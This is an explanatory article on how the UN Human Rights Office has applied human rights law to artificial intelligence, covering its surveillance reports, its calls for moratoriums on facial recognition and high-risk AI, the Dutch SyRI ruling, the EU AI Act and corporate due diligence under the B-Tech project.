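# The UN Human Rights Office on artificial intelligence

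## What the Office is and how it came to work on AI, to 2020

The Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR, or "the Office") is the department of the UN secretariat that works on human rights. It is based in Geneva and led by the High Commissioner. It holds that existing human rights law covers artificial intelligence, that governments have duties and companies have responsibilities when they use it, and that some uses should stop, either for good or until safeguards exist. The Office cannot make anyone comply. It works through reports, advice and public statements, and most of its arguments about AI grew out of earlier work on government surveillance.

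### Powers and people

The UN General Assembly set out the mandate in *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994), the published text of a resolution it adopted in December 1993. The Secretary-General appoints the High Commissioner, with the Assembly's approval, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. The High Commissioner must promote and protect all human rights, make recommendations to UN bodies, hold a dialogue with every government, coordinate the UN's human rights work, give technical help to states that ask for it, and report once a year. The High Commissioner must also respect the sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction of states.

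Nothing in that list allows the High Commissioner to make law, fine a company or order a police force to switch off its cameras. According to UN Geneva, the UN's public information site in the city, no mechanism in the wider system can force a government to honour its human rights commitments, although many of the treaties are legally binding. So a government bound by a treaty is not bound by the Office's opinion that a surveillance programme breaches that treaty.

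Two High Commissioners have led most of the work on AI. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, served from September 2018 to August 2022. Volker Türk, an Austrian lawyer with a long UN career, succeeded her in October 2022. Among the staff, Peggy Hicks appears most often. She and Mona Rishmawi, the head of the Office's rule of law branch, presented its 2020 report on protests to the press, according to UN Geneva's *OHCHR report press conference 25 June 2020* (2020). Hicks presented the Office's report on AI and privacy with Tim Engelhardt, a human rights officer, according to UN Geneva's *OHCHR Hybrid press conference* (2021). Scott Campbell has led the Office's team on digital technology.

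### How a resolution becomes a report

The Office rarely picks the subject of its major reports alone. The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected member states, or the General Assembly requests them by resolution. The report on AI is typical. In December 2018 the Assembly invited further discussion of how profiling, automated decisions and machine learning affect privacy. The following September, the UN Human Rights Council's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2019), a resolution adopted without a vote, took up the subject and asked the High Commissioner to hold a one-day expert seminar and deliver a report a year later. The Office held the seminar online over two days in May 2020, called for written submissions and postponed the report. It was published as OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), in which Bachelet called for moratoriums on some AI systems.

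States therefore choose a report's topic and deadline, and the Office decides what it argues. The Council does not have to agree with the result. In its 2019 resolution, the Council noted the Office's earlier privacy reports "with interest", which in diplomatic language is much weaker than endorsing them.

Several other bodies write about AI under the UN's name, and readers often mistake their texts for the Office's. This is an easy mistake because, according to the Geneva Internet Platform, a digital policy observatory, the Office serves as secretariat to the Council and the treaty bodies. Each treaty body is a committee of independent experts whom states elect to monitor a particular human rights treaty. Special procedures are independent experts, many with the title of special rapporteur, whom the Council appoints to follow a theme or a country. The UN gives them staff support but no salary,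 and they do not speak for the Office. The Council also has an Advisory Committee of experts that carries out studies for it.

Four texts by UN treaty bodies and the Human Rights Council's Advisory Committee often come up in discussions of AI. General recommendation No. 36 (2020), from the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, advises states on preventing racial profiling by police and covers the risk of algorithmic bias when police use AI. General Comment No. 25 (2021), from the Committee on the Rights of the Child, explains how states should apply the children's rights convention in the digital environment. The Advisory Committee's 2021 report on new and emerging digital technologies surveys their effects across all human rights. Its later report on neurotechnology surveys the human rights effects of devices that read or alter brain activity.

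The Office draws on such texts and sometimes adopts the demands in them. In 2019 the special rapporteur on freedom of expression called on states to stop licensing exports of surveillance technology until they could confine its use to lawful purposes. The Office made this call its own position in 2020, when it repeated the call in its report on protests and added that the High Commissioner supported it.

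### Privacy and the test for limiting it

Most of the Office's early reasoning on AI starts from privacy. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that 167 states had ratified by 2014, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. The article does not define "arbitrary" or "unlawful", and unlike some other articles of the Covenant, it does not list the grounds on which a state may limit the right.

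OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014) filled that gap from court rulings, expert principles and the views of the Human Rights Committee, the treaty body for the Covenant. The result is a test, usually known by the names of its parts: legality, necessity and proportionality. In order, it runs like this:

1. Is there an interference at all? Collecting and keeping data about someone's communications is enough, even if nobody ever looks at the data.
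2. Does a law permit it? The law must be public, and precise enough for people to see who may watch whom, in what circumstances and for how long. Secret rules do not count, and neither does a national law that itself conflicts with the Covenant.
3. Does the measure serve a legitimate aim? Preventing terrorism or other crime can qualify.
4. Is it necessary for that aim? It must have some chance of working, and it must be the least intrusive option available.
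5. Is it proportionate? What it costs people in privacy must not exceed what it gains.

The state must prove that a measure passes every step. Even then, the measure must leave the essence of the right intact and must not discriminate.

The Office's case against mass surveillance rests mainly on the last step. An intelligence agency might defend a programme that stores everyone's call records by pointing to the few suspects it finds. The Office replied that finding needles in a haystack is not enough. It said the proper measure is "the impact of the measures on the haystack", which here means everyone whose records are stored, weighed against the harm the agency is trying to prevent.

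This test has two limits. It rests on expert bodies' interpretation of article 17, so a government that rejects their interpretation can also reject much of the test. Proportionality is also a matter of judgement, and often depends on benefits that only the security services can see. Placing the burden of proof on the state helps with the second problem, but only where a court or an independent overseer can demand the proof.

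### What companies should do

The Covenant binds states, but companies build and run much of the technology. The Office addresses companies through the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the political scientist John Ruggie developed over six years. Under the first of the principles' three pillars, states must protect people from abuses by companies, through laws, regulation and courts. Under the second, companies must respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government does. Under the third, victims must have access to a remedy. The Human Rights Council endorsed the principles unanimously in June 2011, but the United Nations presents them as a global standard, not a legally binding document.

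The central demand on companies is human rights due diligence, a continuing process that OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2018) set out in four steps. The company studies how its activities may harm people's rights (a human rights impact assessment), acts to prevent or reduce that harm, tracks whether the action worked, and reports on what it did. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it should also provide a remedy or help to provide one.

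In the Office's view, a company can contribute to an abuse that someone else commits. The Office's example is a company that hands user data to a government, which then uses the data to trace and prosecute dissidents. Firms that sell surveillance technology should assess the risks to human rights before each sale, write safeguards into the contract and periodically review how the buyer uses the product.

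### From mass surveillance to machine learning

The 2014 report responded to revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ. The General Assembly requested it in a December 2013 resolution on digital privacy, which 57 states co-sponsored. Navi Pillay, then High Commissioner, released the report on 16 July 2014.

Several of the report's arguments carried over to AI, although AI was not its subject. OHCHR argued that bulk records of who contacted whom, when and from where, known as metadata, can reveal more about a person's habits, relationships and identity than the messages themselves. It was therefore not persuaded by some contributors' claim that collecting metadata does not intrude on privacy the way reading a message does. OHCHR also argued that a state owes foreigners the protection of the Covenant when it taps a cable abroad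 or has legal authority over a company holding their data. The United States has long disputed that the Covenant binds a state outside its own territory.

In 2014 the Office said that bulk surveillance programmes "may" be arbitrary even when they have a legitimate aim and a basis in public law. Its 2018 report took a firmer position, quoting an earlier UN document that indiscriminate mass surveillance is "not permissible under international human rights law", because nobody can assess necessity and proportionality for each person when the system covers everyone.

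That second report came out in August 2018, in the last weeks of Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein's term as High Commissioner. The Council had asked for principles and best practices, including for companies. The Office drew on an expert workshop and 63 written submissions. AI now appeared in the opening paragraph. OHCHR warned that big data and AI allow governments and companies to infer people's physical and mental characteristics, build detailed profiles of them and make decisions about them, often automatically. It named risk scores in criminal sentencing, "predictive policing" that flags people as potential threats, and facial recognition in stations and airports.

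Its main practical contribution was a set of minimum standards for personal data, drawn from existing instruments such as the Council of Europe's data protection convention. Anyone who processes personal data should have the person's consent or another legal basis. They should state a purpose, collect no more data than it requires, keep the data accurate and secure, and be accountable for compliance. People should be able to see and correct their data, have unlawfully held data deleted and, under the newer instruments, object to the processing. An independent authority should have the power to investigate and impose penalties.

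The standard that bears most directly on AI is that these rights should also cover information that a machine has "derived, inferred and predicted", if it counts as personal data. Under a narrower rule, a person could correct their address on file but not a software prediction that they are ill or likely to reoffend.

The Office also asked states to deploy data-intensive systems, including biometric ones, only when they can demonstrate that the systems are necessary and proportionate. It was less sure how to help people who cannot see or challenge an algorithm's reasoning. It drew on a submission from the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project (2018), a University of Essex research group that had also taken part in the workshop, and suggested expert auditing bodies as one possibility. It left the wider effects of machine learning for further study, and the Council requested a report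 on AI a year later.

### Facial recognition at protests

Before that report was ready, the Office had asked for a halt to one use of AI. OHCHR's *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights* (2020), which the Council had requested in 2018, appeared in June 2020, during worldwide protests against racism and police violence. It also covers internet shutdowns, phone interception and less-lethal weapons, but its pages on facial recognition mattered most for what came later.

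Facial recognition software turns a face in an image into a digital "template" and compares it with templates in a database. It outputs a probability, and the operator decides how high that must be to count as a match. The Office objected first to errors. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, a march of 200,000 people would produce 200 wrong identifications, and each could lead to a detention. The second objection was to bias. Research by Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and others had found commercial face analysis systems less accurate for women and people with darker skin.

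A third objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate system. To find one face in a crowd, the cameras must process every face in view without consent, which the Office described as interference on a "mass and indiscriminate scale". Crowds have traditionally given protesters some protection against being singled out, and people who expect the police to identify them may stay at home. The report noted that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had doubted whether the technology could ever pass the test of necessity and proportionality at a peaceful protest, but the Office did not quite adopt that conclusion.

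Its recommendations to states have two layers. Paragraph 53(h) is absolute: never use facial recognition to identify people who are taking part peacefully in an assembly. Paragraph 53(j) calls for a moratorium on any use of the technology in the context of peaceful assemblies, which would include a search for a suspect in the crowd. The moratorium should last at least until the authorities can show that they comply with privacy and data protection standards, and that the system has no significant problems of accuracy or discrimination. States must also have put five further measures in place:

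- human rights due diligence before deployment and for as long as the system is in use
- independent oversight, with states to consider requiring an independent body's approval before each use
- strict privacy and data protection laws that cover facial templates
- transparency, including public consultation and information about the purchase, the supplier and the accuracy of the system
- where private companies supply or run the system, a request that they carry out due diligence of their own and build data protection and non-discrimination into the design

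Paragraphs 53(h) and 53(j) are compatible, but they rest on different objections. Better software and laws could satisfy everything in 53(j) without reducing the deterrent effect on protesters, which if anything grows as the software improves. Only 53(h) addresses that effect. Bachelet's public statement blurred the difference. The news agency UNB quoted her as saying that facial recognition should not be used at peaceful protests "without essential safeguards", which is weaker than either paragraph.

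Under the moratorium, authorities must "demonstrate" that they meet the conditions, but OHCHR did not say who would judge whether they had, so a police force could in principle certify itself. The moratorium also applied only to peaceful assemblies, and left out the stations, airports and borders where the Office had described the same technology two years before.

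## The 2021 call for moratoriums and its test in law, 2021 to 2024

In September 2021 the Office extended its call for a moratorium beyond protests. Michelle Bachelet asked states to suspend remote biometric recognition in all public spaces, including the stations and airports that the 2020 protest report had left out. She also asked them to suspend other AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and to ban some uses. The Office gave its reasons in the report on AI and privacy that the Human Rights Council had requested two years earlier.

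### How AI systems threaten rights

The Office traced the danger to four features of AI systems. The systems usually need large data sets, often of personal data, which gives companies and governments a reason to collect more and keep it longer. Data brokers acquire, merge and share this data. Merging can identify people in supposedly anonymous records, and old data may be wrong or may be used for purposes nobody had in mind when it was collected.

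The systems also infer things that people never disclosed, a danger the Office had warned about in 2018. With the right data, an analyst can estimate how many people in a neighbourhood attend a certain place of worship. These inferences are only probabilities, but officials and companies act on them.

Even a small error rate harms many people when a system covers a whole population, as with false matches at a large protest. The Office added that buyers often expect too much of these systems. It cited a review of hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing Covid-19 or predicting its risks, none of which proved fit for clinical use.

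Finally, outsiders often cannot tell how a system reached its result. Some machine-learning models find patterns that are difficult or impossible to explain, which is known as the "black box" problem. In other cases, the government or company that runs the system keeps its workings secret.

OHCHR then examined these problems in four areas of use. In policing and border control, forecasting software learns from records that reflect where officers have looked for crime, so it can send them back to the same minorities. The Office concluded that a software prediction should not by itself count as reasonable suspicion, because it is only a probability. It was more critical of emotion recognition software, which is supposed to read a person's state of mind from their face. Researchers have found only a weak link between expressions and emotions, and expressions vary between cultures, so police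 who use such software in an interrogation put the right to a fair trial at risk.

At work, employers use AI to hire, monitor and dismiss people. A hiring algorithm that learns from a company's past preference for white, middle-aged men will reproduce it. During the pandemic, monitoring software spread to workers' homes, and the Office doubted that employees who need the job can freely refuse to be monitored. Online, a handful of companies hold profiles of billions of people and use these profiles to decide what each person sees. In some cases, recommendation software has suggested perpetrators of violence to their victims as possible friends. The fourth area, public services, includes the use of AI in decisions about welfare payments and which families childcare services should visit.

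### One ban and two moratoriums

Much of the news coverage merged the Office's calls for a ban and a moratorium. The headline of ABC News' *Citing human rights risks, UN calls for ban on certain AI tech* (Thorbecke, 2021) described a "ban" that would last until safeguards existed, which is a moratorium. The headline of Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Calls for Moratorium* applied the moratorium to the use of artificial intelligence in general. Even UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021) opened with a call for moratoriums on AI systems without limiting it to high-risk ones. The Office's press release, which Scoop reproduced as *Artificial Intelligence Risks To Privacy Demand Urgent Action* (2021), had kept the ban and the moratorium separate.

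OHCHR made three separate demands of states in paragraph 59 of the report:

- Ban AI applications that nobody can operate in compliance with human rights law (59(c)). Paragraph 45 gives two examples: social scoring of individuals by governments, and systems that sort people into groups on discriminatory grounds.
- Suspend the sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk for human rights, unless and until adequate safeguards are in place (also 59(c)).
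- Suspend remote biometric recognition in public spaces (59(d)). This moratorium should last at least until states meet the conditions that the Office had set for protests in 2020, on data protection, accuracy, discrimination and oversight.

Whether states should ban or suspend a use depends largely on the necessity and proportionality test. If a use would fail the test however well it was built and supervised, states should ban it. If it fails because the law is missing or the software is poor, they should suspend it until that changes. Neither demand would apply to a spam filter or a translation program.

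Paragraph 45 also calls for moratoriums on "potentially high-risk technology", such as live facial recognition, but its condition for lifting them is much stricter than the one in paragraph 59. States must first ensure that the technology's use "cannot violate human rights". Hardly any police tool could meet that standard, so under this wording the moratorium would be a ban in practice, whereas a state could realistically end it under paragraph 59.

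### The Dutch welfare-fraud case

The report's main example from public services is a Dutch court case that shows how the necessity and proportionality test applies to a real system. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), civil society groups challenged the law behind *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI), a system the government used to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The court applied article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life much as article 17 of the Covenant does.

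SyRI linked files from bodies such as municipalities, the tax administration and the benefits agencies. Software compared the files with risk indicators and gave points for each match, with more points for rarer indicators. If someone's total passed a threshold, analysts at a government inspectorate examined the case and could file a "risk report", which marked the person as worth investigating. The report could stay on a register for two years, and the government did not have to tell the person about it.

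The interference with privacy was clear. The law allowed the use of 17 categories of data, and the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible". The legal basis had been in force since 2014, but the court did not decide whether it was clear enough. Neither side disputed that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim.

The court also sided with the government on general necessity. The claimants argued that SyRI did not work and that stricter checks on new applications would be enough. The court replied that fraud was costing large sums, including 153 million euros in social security, and that the state did not have to prove beforehand that the tool worked. It also found too little evidence that stricter checks could replace the system.

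The court found that the SyRI law did not strike the fair balance that proportionality requires, and declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, even from the court, because it feared that people would adjust their behaviour. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the model was valid, and people it flagged could hardly defend themselves. No independent body reviewed a project before it began. Each agency judged whether its own data were necessary, and the committee that advised on projects was made up of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

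OHCHR's summary of the case goes further than the judgment. The Office wrote that the court had banned the system, and that the system's focus on low-income and minority neighbourhoods had led to de facto discrimination. The Hague District Court found a risk of bias against poorer people and immigrants, but did not find that discrimination had happened. Because of the secrecy around the system, it could not assess whether the safeguards were enough. It also held that risk profiling is not unlawful in itself, and that using SyRI only in "problem districts" is not necessarily disproportionate. By the Office's own categories, the ruling is closer to a moratorium than a ban, since a new law with an open model and independent review might be lawful.

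The secrecy was also the government's choice, not a result of complicated technology. The government described SyRI as a "simple decision tree", and the court accepted for the purposes of the case that it did not use deep learning. A ban or moratorium limited to advanced AI would not have covered SyRI.

IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* describes the ruling as one of the first to strike down a welfare-fraud detection system for breaching privacy. The judgment came 19 months before the Office's report, so the report could not have influenced it. Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, submitted a brief to the court, according to the American Society of International Law, but he did not speak for the Office.

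### Spyware, encryption and cameras

The Office also continued its work on surveillance. In July 2021 a group of journalists, with Amnesty International's support, revealed how widely governments had used Pegasus, a program that gives its operator full access to a target's phone. In OHCHR's *Use of spyware to surveil journalists and human rights defenders* (2021), Bachelet argued that such deep intrusion could be justified only in investigations of serious crimes and grave security threats. If the allegations were even partly true, she said, governments had crossed that line "again and again with total impunity". She asked states to stop unlawful surveillance and regulate the trade, but she did not yet call for a moratorium. A group of UN experts called for one in August, and the Office did the same in September.

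OHCHR published another report on privacy in August 2022. It noted that at least 65 governments had acquired commercial spyware, and that NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, had admitted that its customers target 12,000 to 13,000 people a year. Pegasus can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything. An intruder can also plant evidence by adding files to a device. The Office repeated its call for a moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of hacking tools. Where states do use them, it wanted them to get a judge's approval first, target a specific suspect, and prove that less intrusive methods had failed or would be futile.

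The same report defended encryption, which keeps anyone except the sender and recipient from reading a message. The Office rejected laws that force companies to build in a "back door" for the police, because criminals and other governments can use it too. It was almost as sceptical of client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks each message before encrypting it. Such scanning affects everyone who uses the service, and even an accurate scanner will flag many innocent people. The Office thought it unlikely that a general requirement to scan could be proportionate, even for a legitimate aim such as finding images of child abuse.

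In its 2022 report, the Office put more weight on whether surveillance of public spaces works at all. Most studies it cited had found that cameras reduce some kinds of crime, such as vehicle crime, modestly at most, and generally do not affect violent crime. It also reported that a widely used gunshot detection system was wrong in 89 per cent of cases. That figure deserves some caution, because one of the Office's sources, Chicago's inspector general, had found that alerts rarely lead to evidence of a gun crime, and failing to find a cartridge does not prove that nobody fired. Even so, a government that has to prove that surveillance is necessary needs better evidence than this, and the Office was stricter here than the Dutch court had been.

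The Office also said that if states use biometric recognition in public at all after the moratorium, they should do so only against serious crime or serious threats to public safety, with independent authorisation and regular audits. These limits would rule out routine street monitoring, however accurate the technology becomes.

*Digital Border Governance* (McGregor and Molnar, 2023), a study by the University of Essex in collaboration with the Office, dealt separately with borders. As JURIST's *UN report says border surveillance technology and decision algorithms may endanger human* (2023) summarised it, algorithmic risk scores for deciding whom to detain could discriminate by gender, race or ethnicity, and states should publish human rights assessments of the border technology they propose. McGregor and Molnar also wanted states to consider a blanket ban on some types of border technology,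 according to the University of Essex's *Digital technology discriminating against people at borders study finds* (2023). The UN Secretary-General then had the Office draft principles and guidelines on the subject. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, described them as forthcoming in December 2025.

### What counts as high risk

The report never defines "high risk", so a government could accept the moratorium on high-risk systems and then decide that none of its own systems qualify. In place of a definition, OHCHR proposed that legal requirements should be stricter where the risk to human rights is higher, and that lawmakers should begin with areas where individuals have most to lose, including policing, social protection, employment, health care and education. The Office also wanted states to give up any use of AI in public services whose risks they could not effectively mitigate.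 Its 2026 report restates this as a duty to refrain from deployment.

A sliding scale is sensible guidance for a legislature, but a moratorium needs a threshold to determine which uses it covers. A list of sectors does not provide that threshold, because a hospital may use AI both to order bandages and to decide who gets a transplant.

The report did not bind any state either. In its next resolution on digital privacy, adopted that autumn, the UN Human Rights Council again noted the Office's reports only "with interest". The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) welcomed parts of the resolution but urged the Council to support a moratorium on private surveillance technology and a ban on technologies that cannot comply with human rights law.

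### The EU AI Act

The European Union, unlike the Office, could write bans and risk categories into binding law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, five months before Bachelet's report, and the proposal already included limits on live biometric identification by police. The Office cited the proposal as a welcome example, and cited an EU submission in support of its own call to ban social scoring. The overlap between the Act and the report is therefore not evidence that the Office shaped the Act.

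The Office did try to influence the final negotiations. Türk (2023) wrote to the EU institutions on 8 November 2023, listing his Office's concerns in *Open letter to European Union highlights issues with AI Act*. The table compares his main points with the Act as adopted in June 2024, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

| Subject | Türk's position | The final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Strict limits or prohibition; welcomed the European Parliament's "strong position" | Ban with three groups of exceptions |
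| Sorting people by biometric data | Ban where it sorts by skin colour, gender or other protected characteristics | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation; gender is not listed |
| Inferring emotions | Ban | Ban at work and in education only, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predicting crime by individuals | Ban | Ban only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
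| Untargeted scraping of facial images | Ban | Ban |
| Companies deciding that their own system is not high-risk | Opposed | Allowed on certain conditions |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | For public and private users of AI | For public bodies, private providers of public services, and some uses in credit and insurance |
| National security | No blanket exemption | Outside the Act if that, defence or military use is the system's only purpose |

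The exceptions for live facial recognition allow police to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious offences. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. These rules are close to what OHCHR had said in 2022 about use after a moratorium. But the Act does not make police wait until they have shown that the technology is accurate and free of discrimination, which was the point of the moratorium. It also treats identifying people from recorded footage as high-risk instead of banning it, although the Office had warned that this can be just as intrusive as live recognition.

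The gap is wider on emotion recognition because the Act's ban does not cover its use in police stops and interrogations, which was the Office's main objection in 2021.

Türk's letter gave campaigners an authority to cite. In Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023), 70 civil society groups and 34 experts told the negotiators on 8 December that the High Commissioner backed the Parliament's position on prohibitions. Within a week, the negotiators reached a deal that Access Now's *AI Act* page describes as "Human rights protections…with exceptions". There is no evidence that the letter changed any clause.

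Türk's objection to self-assessment has since become more important. The Act lists high-risk uses, which gives lawmakers the threshold that the Office's report lacked, but a company can exempt a listed system if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. Türk had warned that letting companies make this judgment would create legal uncertainty and weaken enforcement. The Act provides a partial safeguard by requiring the company to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

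Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to drop the registration duty for companies that exempt themselves. EDRi's open letter *Safeguard the AI Act* (15 April 2026) shows that the Parliament and the member states both wanted to restore that duty, but the amendment was not yet settled. Under both versions, the public database would show that a company had exempted its system from the high-risk rules but not its reason for doing so.

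## Company duties and UN negotiations after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2025

Volker Türk took office in October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In early November he wrote an open letter to Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, urging him to make human rights central to how he ran the platform. Türk wrote that it was not an encouraging start that Musk had reportedly dismissed the company's whole human rights team and most of its ethical AI staff.

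The Office's 2021 demands were addressed to states and focused on particular uses of AI, such as scanning faces in a street. A chatbot can draft a letter, write code or impersonate a politician, so there is no single use for a state to suspend. The public also gets it directly from the company that built it. The Office therefore needed to define companies' duties to people more clearly.

### B-Tech

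The Office launched its B-Tech project in 2019 to work out what the UN Guiding Principles, which apply to every industry, mean for technology companies. In 2022 the Office reported that some companies and investors were asking for more clarity, while much of the sector had not engaged with human rights risks at all. B-Tech publishes guidance, consults governments, researchers and civil society, and runs a "community of practice" in which company staff discuss common problems with the Office. It does not inspect companies or rule on complaints against them.

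In 2022, still under Bachelet, the Office applied the Guiding Principles to technology companies in a report that the Human Rights Council had requested. It kept the four steps of human rights due diligence but was more specific about when they apply. The Office argued that most harm from digital products arises when people use them, so companies must consider how customers might misuse what they sell. For example, an employer might use social networking tools to monitor and intimidate staff. Companies should begin their assessment during product design and repeat it before major decisions or changes. For an AI developer, that would presumably mean a new assessment before each important release.

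The Office also wanted companies to consider rights beyond privacy and free expression, the two they usually think of first. A property rental platform, for instance, can change a local housing market and so affect people's right to an adequate standard of living.

OHCHR found that companies published few details about their due diligence, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the process worked. Companies also kept consulting the same small groups of campaigners, and many had no direct contact with the people most at risk in the global South.

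### Generative AI and the ten rights

B-Tech spent six months in 2023 researching and consulting on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. That November it released a main paper on responsible development, a taxonomy of harms and an overview of company practice. According to the UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023), states and companies should focus on harm to internationally agreed human rights, and responsibility extends along the whole chain, from suppliers of data and computing to the organisations that use the finished system. The project particularly emphasised due diligence by the developers of the most advanced models. Companies further along the chain depend on it because a firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model usually cannot examine the training data.

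Lazzaro (2024), in *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers*, described the taxonomy as a supplement to the main paper that explores ten human rights. They are:

- freedom from physical and psychological harm
- equality before the law and protection against discrimination
- the right to own property
- freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion
- freedom of expression and access to information
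- the right to take part in public affairs
- the right to work and to gain a living
- the rights of the child
- rights to culture, art and science
- the right to privacy

B-Tech thus sorted harms by the right at stake, rather than by technical fault as an engineer might, which directs attention to the person harmed and to existing law. A company cannot use this classification alone to decide which harm to tackle first. In *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, an interview with UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre in Brussels, an Office staff member explained that the priority depends on the type of tool, the sector and the state of the rule of law in the country.

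Privacy is one example of how a fault in a model creates duties for companies. A language model can memorise parts of its training text, including names and home addresses, and repeat them when a user asks. Suppose a stalker uses a people-search service that runs on such a model and gets the new address of a woman who moved to escape him. Several companies were involved, and their duties under the Guiding Principles differ.

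| Connection to the harm | In this example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes it | The search service, which disclosed the address | Stop, prevent a repeat and provide a remedy |
| Contributes to it | The developer, which trained the model on addresses and released it without testing for leaks | End its own part, press the service to stop and help provide a remedy |
| Is linked to it by a business relationship | The cloud company whose servers run the service | Press the service to stop; it need not provide a remedy itself |

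*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*, a guide from the corporate social responsibility consultancy BSR, reduces the decision to how the company is connected to the harm and how much leverage it has to address it.

The difference between contributing to a harm and being linked to it matters most in practice, because only a company that contributes owes the victim a remedy. Developers therefore have a reason to describe themselves as merely linked to harm their customers cause. The Office had partly countered this argument in 2017, when it said in advice about banks that a business that knows of a continuing harm and fails to take reasonable steps can eventually become a contributor. Leverage is a harder problem, because a developer can cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet but has almost no influence over what people do with a model it has published for download.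 Nearly all the useful due diligence on downloadable models has to happen before release.

### Who enforces the duties, and who writes them

An obvious objection is that these duties are voluntary and that the companies taking part in B-Tech's discussions help shape the guidance that defines them.

Critics also raised broader concerns during the Office's consultations. In November 2024 Frederike Kaltheuner of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, spoke at an expert meeting on applying the Guiding Principles to AI. She warned, in remarks published by the AI Now Institute (2024), that leaving the "structural issues in AI development and deployment" unaddressed would risk worsening inequality, environmental harm and human rights violations. Due diligence is poorly suited to such issues because it requires each company to examine its own conduct, not whether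 a few companies should control the technology. The B-Tech paper that had come closest to this question was OHCHR's *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks* (2021), which presented the Guiding Principles as a way to keep human rights risks out of companies' business models.

The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society groups, asked for safeguards against "corporate capture" in a submission to a related UN consultation, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum calls for stronger regulation, transparency and accountability*. B-Tech's partnership with BSR illustrates the concern. In July 2026 the two began a workstream on building due diligence into product design, and BSR also works for the industry whose duties the guidance will describe. But BSR has experience that the Office lacks. BSR's *Applying the UNGPs to Technology* counts around 100 human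 rights assessments in the organization's work with technology companies.

The Office responds to the criticism that it relies on voluntary measures by calling for a "smart mix" of voluntary and mandatory ones, in which states make parts of companies' responsibility to respect human rights compulsory. It pointed to laws that require companies to report on their due diligence, and to governments that make due diligence a condition of export credit. It also pointed to public procurement, because governments can demand due diligence from companies that sell them technology.

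OHCHR's *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023) goes further. It argues that a state's duty to protect human rights includes "a positive duty to adopt mandatory human rights due diligence legislation", relying on a general comment by the treaty body for economic, social and cultural rights. On this reading, a government that lets companies choose whether to carry out due diligence is failing to meet its own legal obligations.

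States have not accepted that reading. In *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies*, a December 2023 UN General Assembly resolution, they agreed only to "consider" legislation to protect people from abuses in the digital context, and they "encouraged" companies to meet their responsibilities. The European Union adopted a due diligence law for large companies in 2024, but it mostly leaves out harm from how customers use a product, which is where the Office expects most digital harm to occur. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to confine the law to far fewer companies.

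The smart mix does not resolve the complaint about companies' influence. OHCHR reported in 2022 that B-Tech was also developing a tool to help lawmakers check draft rules against the Guiding Principles, so guidance that companies helped to shape could affect binding law.

In 2025 the Office reported to the Council on the Guiding Principles and AI. It recommended that states require due diligence throughout the life of an AI system and give victims effective remedies, according to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. It also asked investors to favour companies that respect human rights, and drew attention to the people who label and clean training data, often in exploitative conditions. A regional project, B-Tech Africa, takes the same approach to technology companies operating in Africa.

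*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, one of the special procedures, covers organisations that buy AI but do not build it. The Working Group found significant gaps in the law on buying and using AI, and criticised the EU's AI Act for allowing companies to export systems that it bans within the EU.

### Technical standards

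Standards are shared technical rules that let a phone made in one country work on a network in another. Companies usually follow them voluntarily, but a standard can gain legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, authorities presume that a high-risk system complies with the law's requirements if it follows the official European standards that cover them. Engineers on a standards committee can therefore settle questions about bias or human oversight that a parliament left open.

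In its 2023 report, the Office explained how choices in technical standards affect rights. Early internet protocols did not include encryption, which contributed to the mass surveillance programmes that the Office had criticised in 2014. Later protocols encrypt most web traffic by default, which protects users even if they know nothing about the protocols.

OHCHR found that few people with human rights expertise take part in setting technical standards, and that participants come disproportionately from large companies in a handful of countries. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's core standards, 38.9 per cent of meeting participants came from the United States, and by one estimate 15 per cent of participants were women. The World Wide Web Consortium had nobody from Africa or from Central and South America on any of the bodies for which it published figures.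 A large company paid 31,800 Swiss francs a year to join the standards work of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. Civil society groups can struggle to follow even one process, and at the ITU a government may object to their membership.

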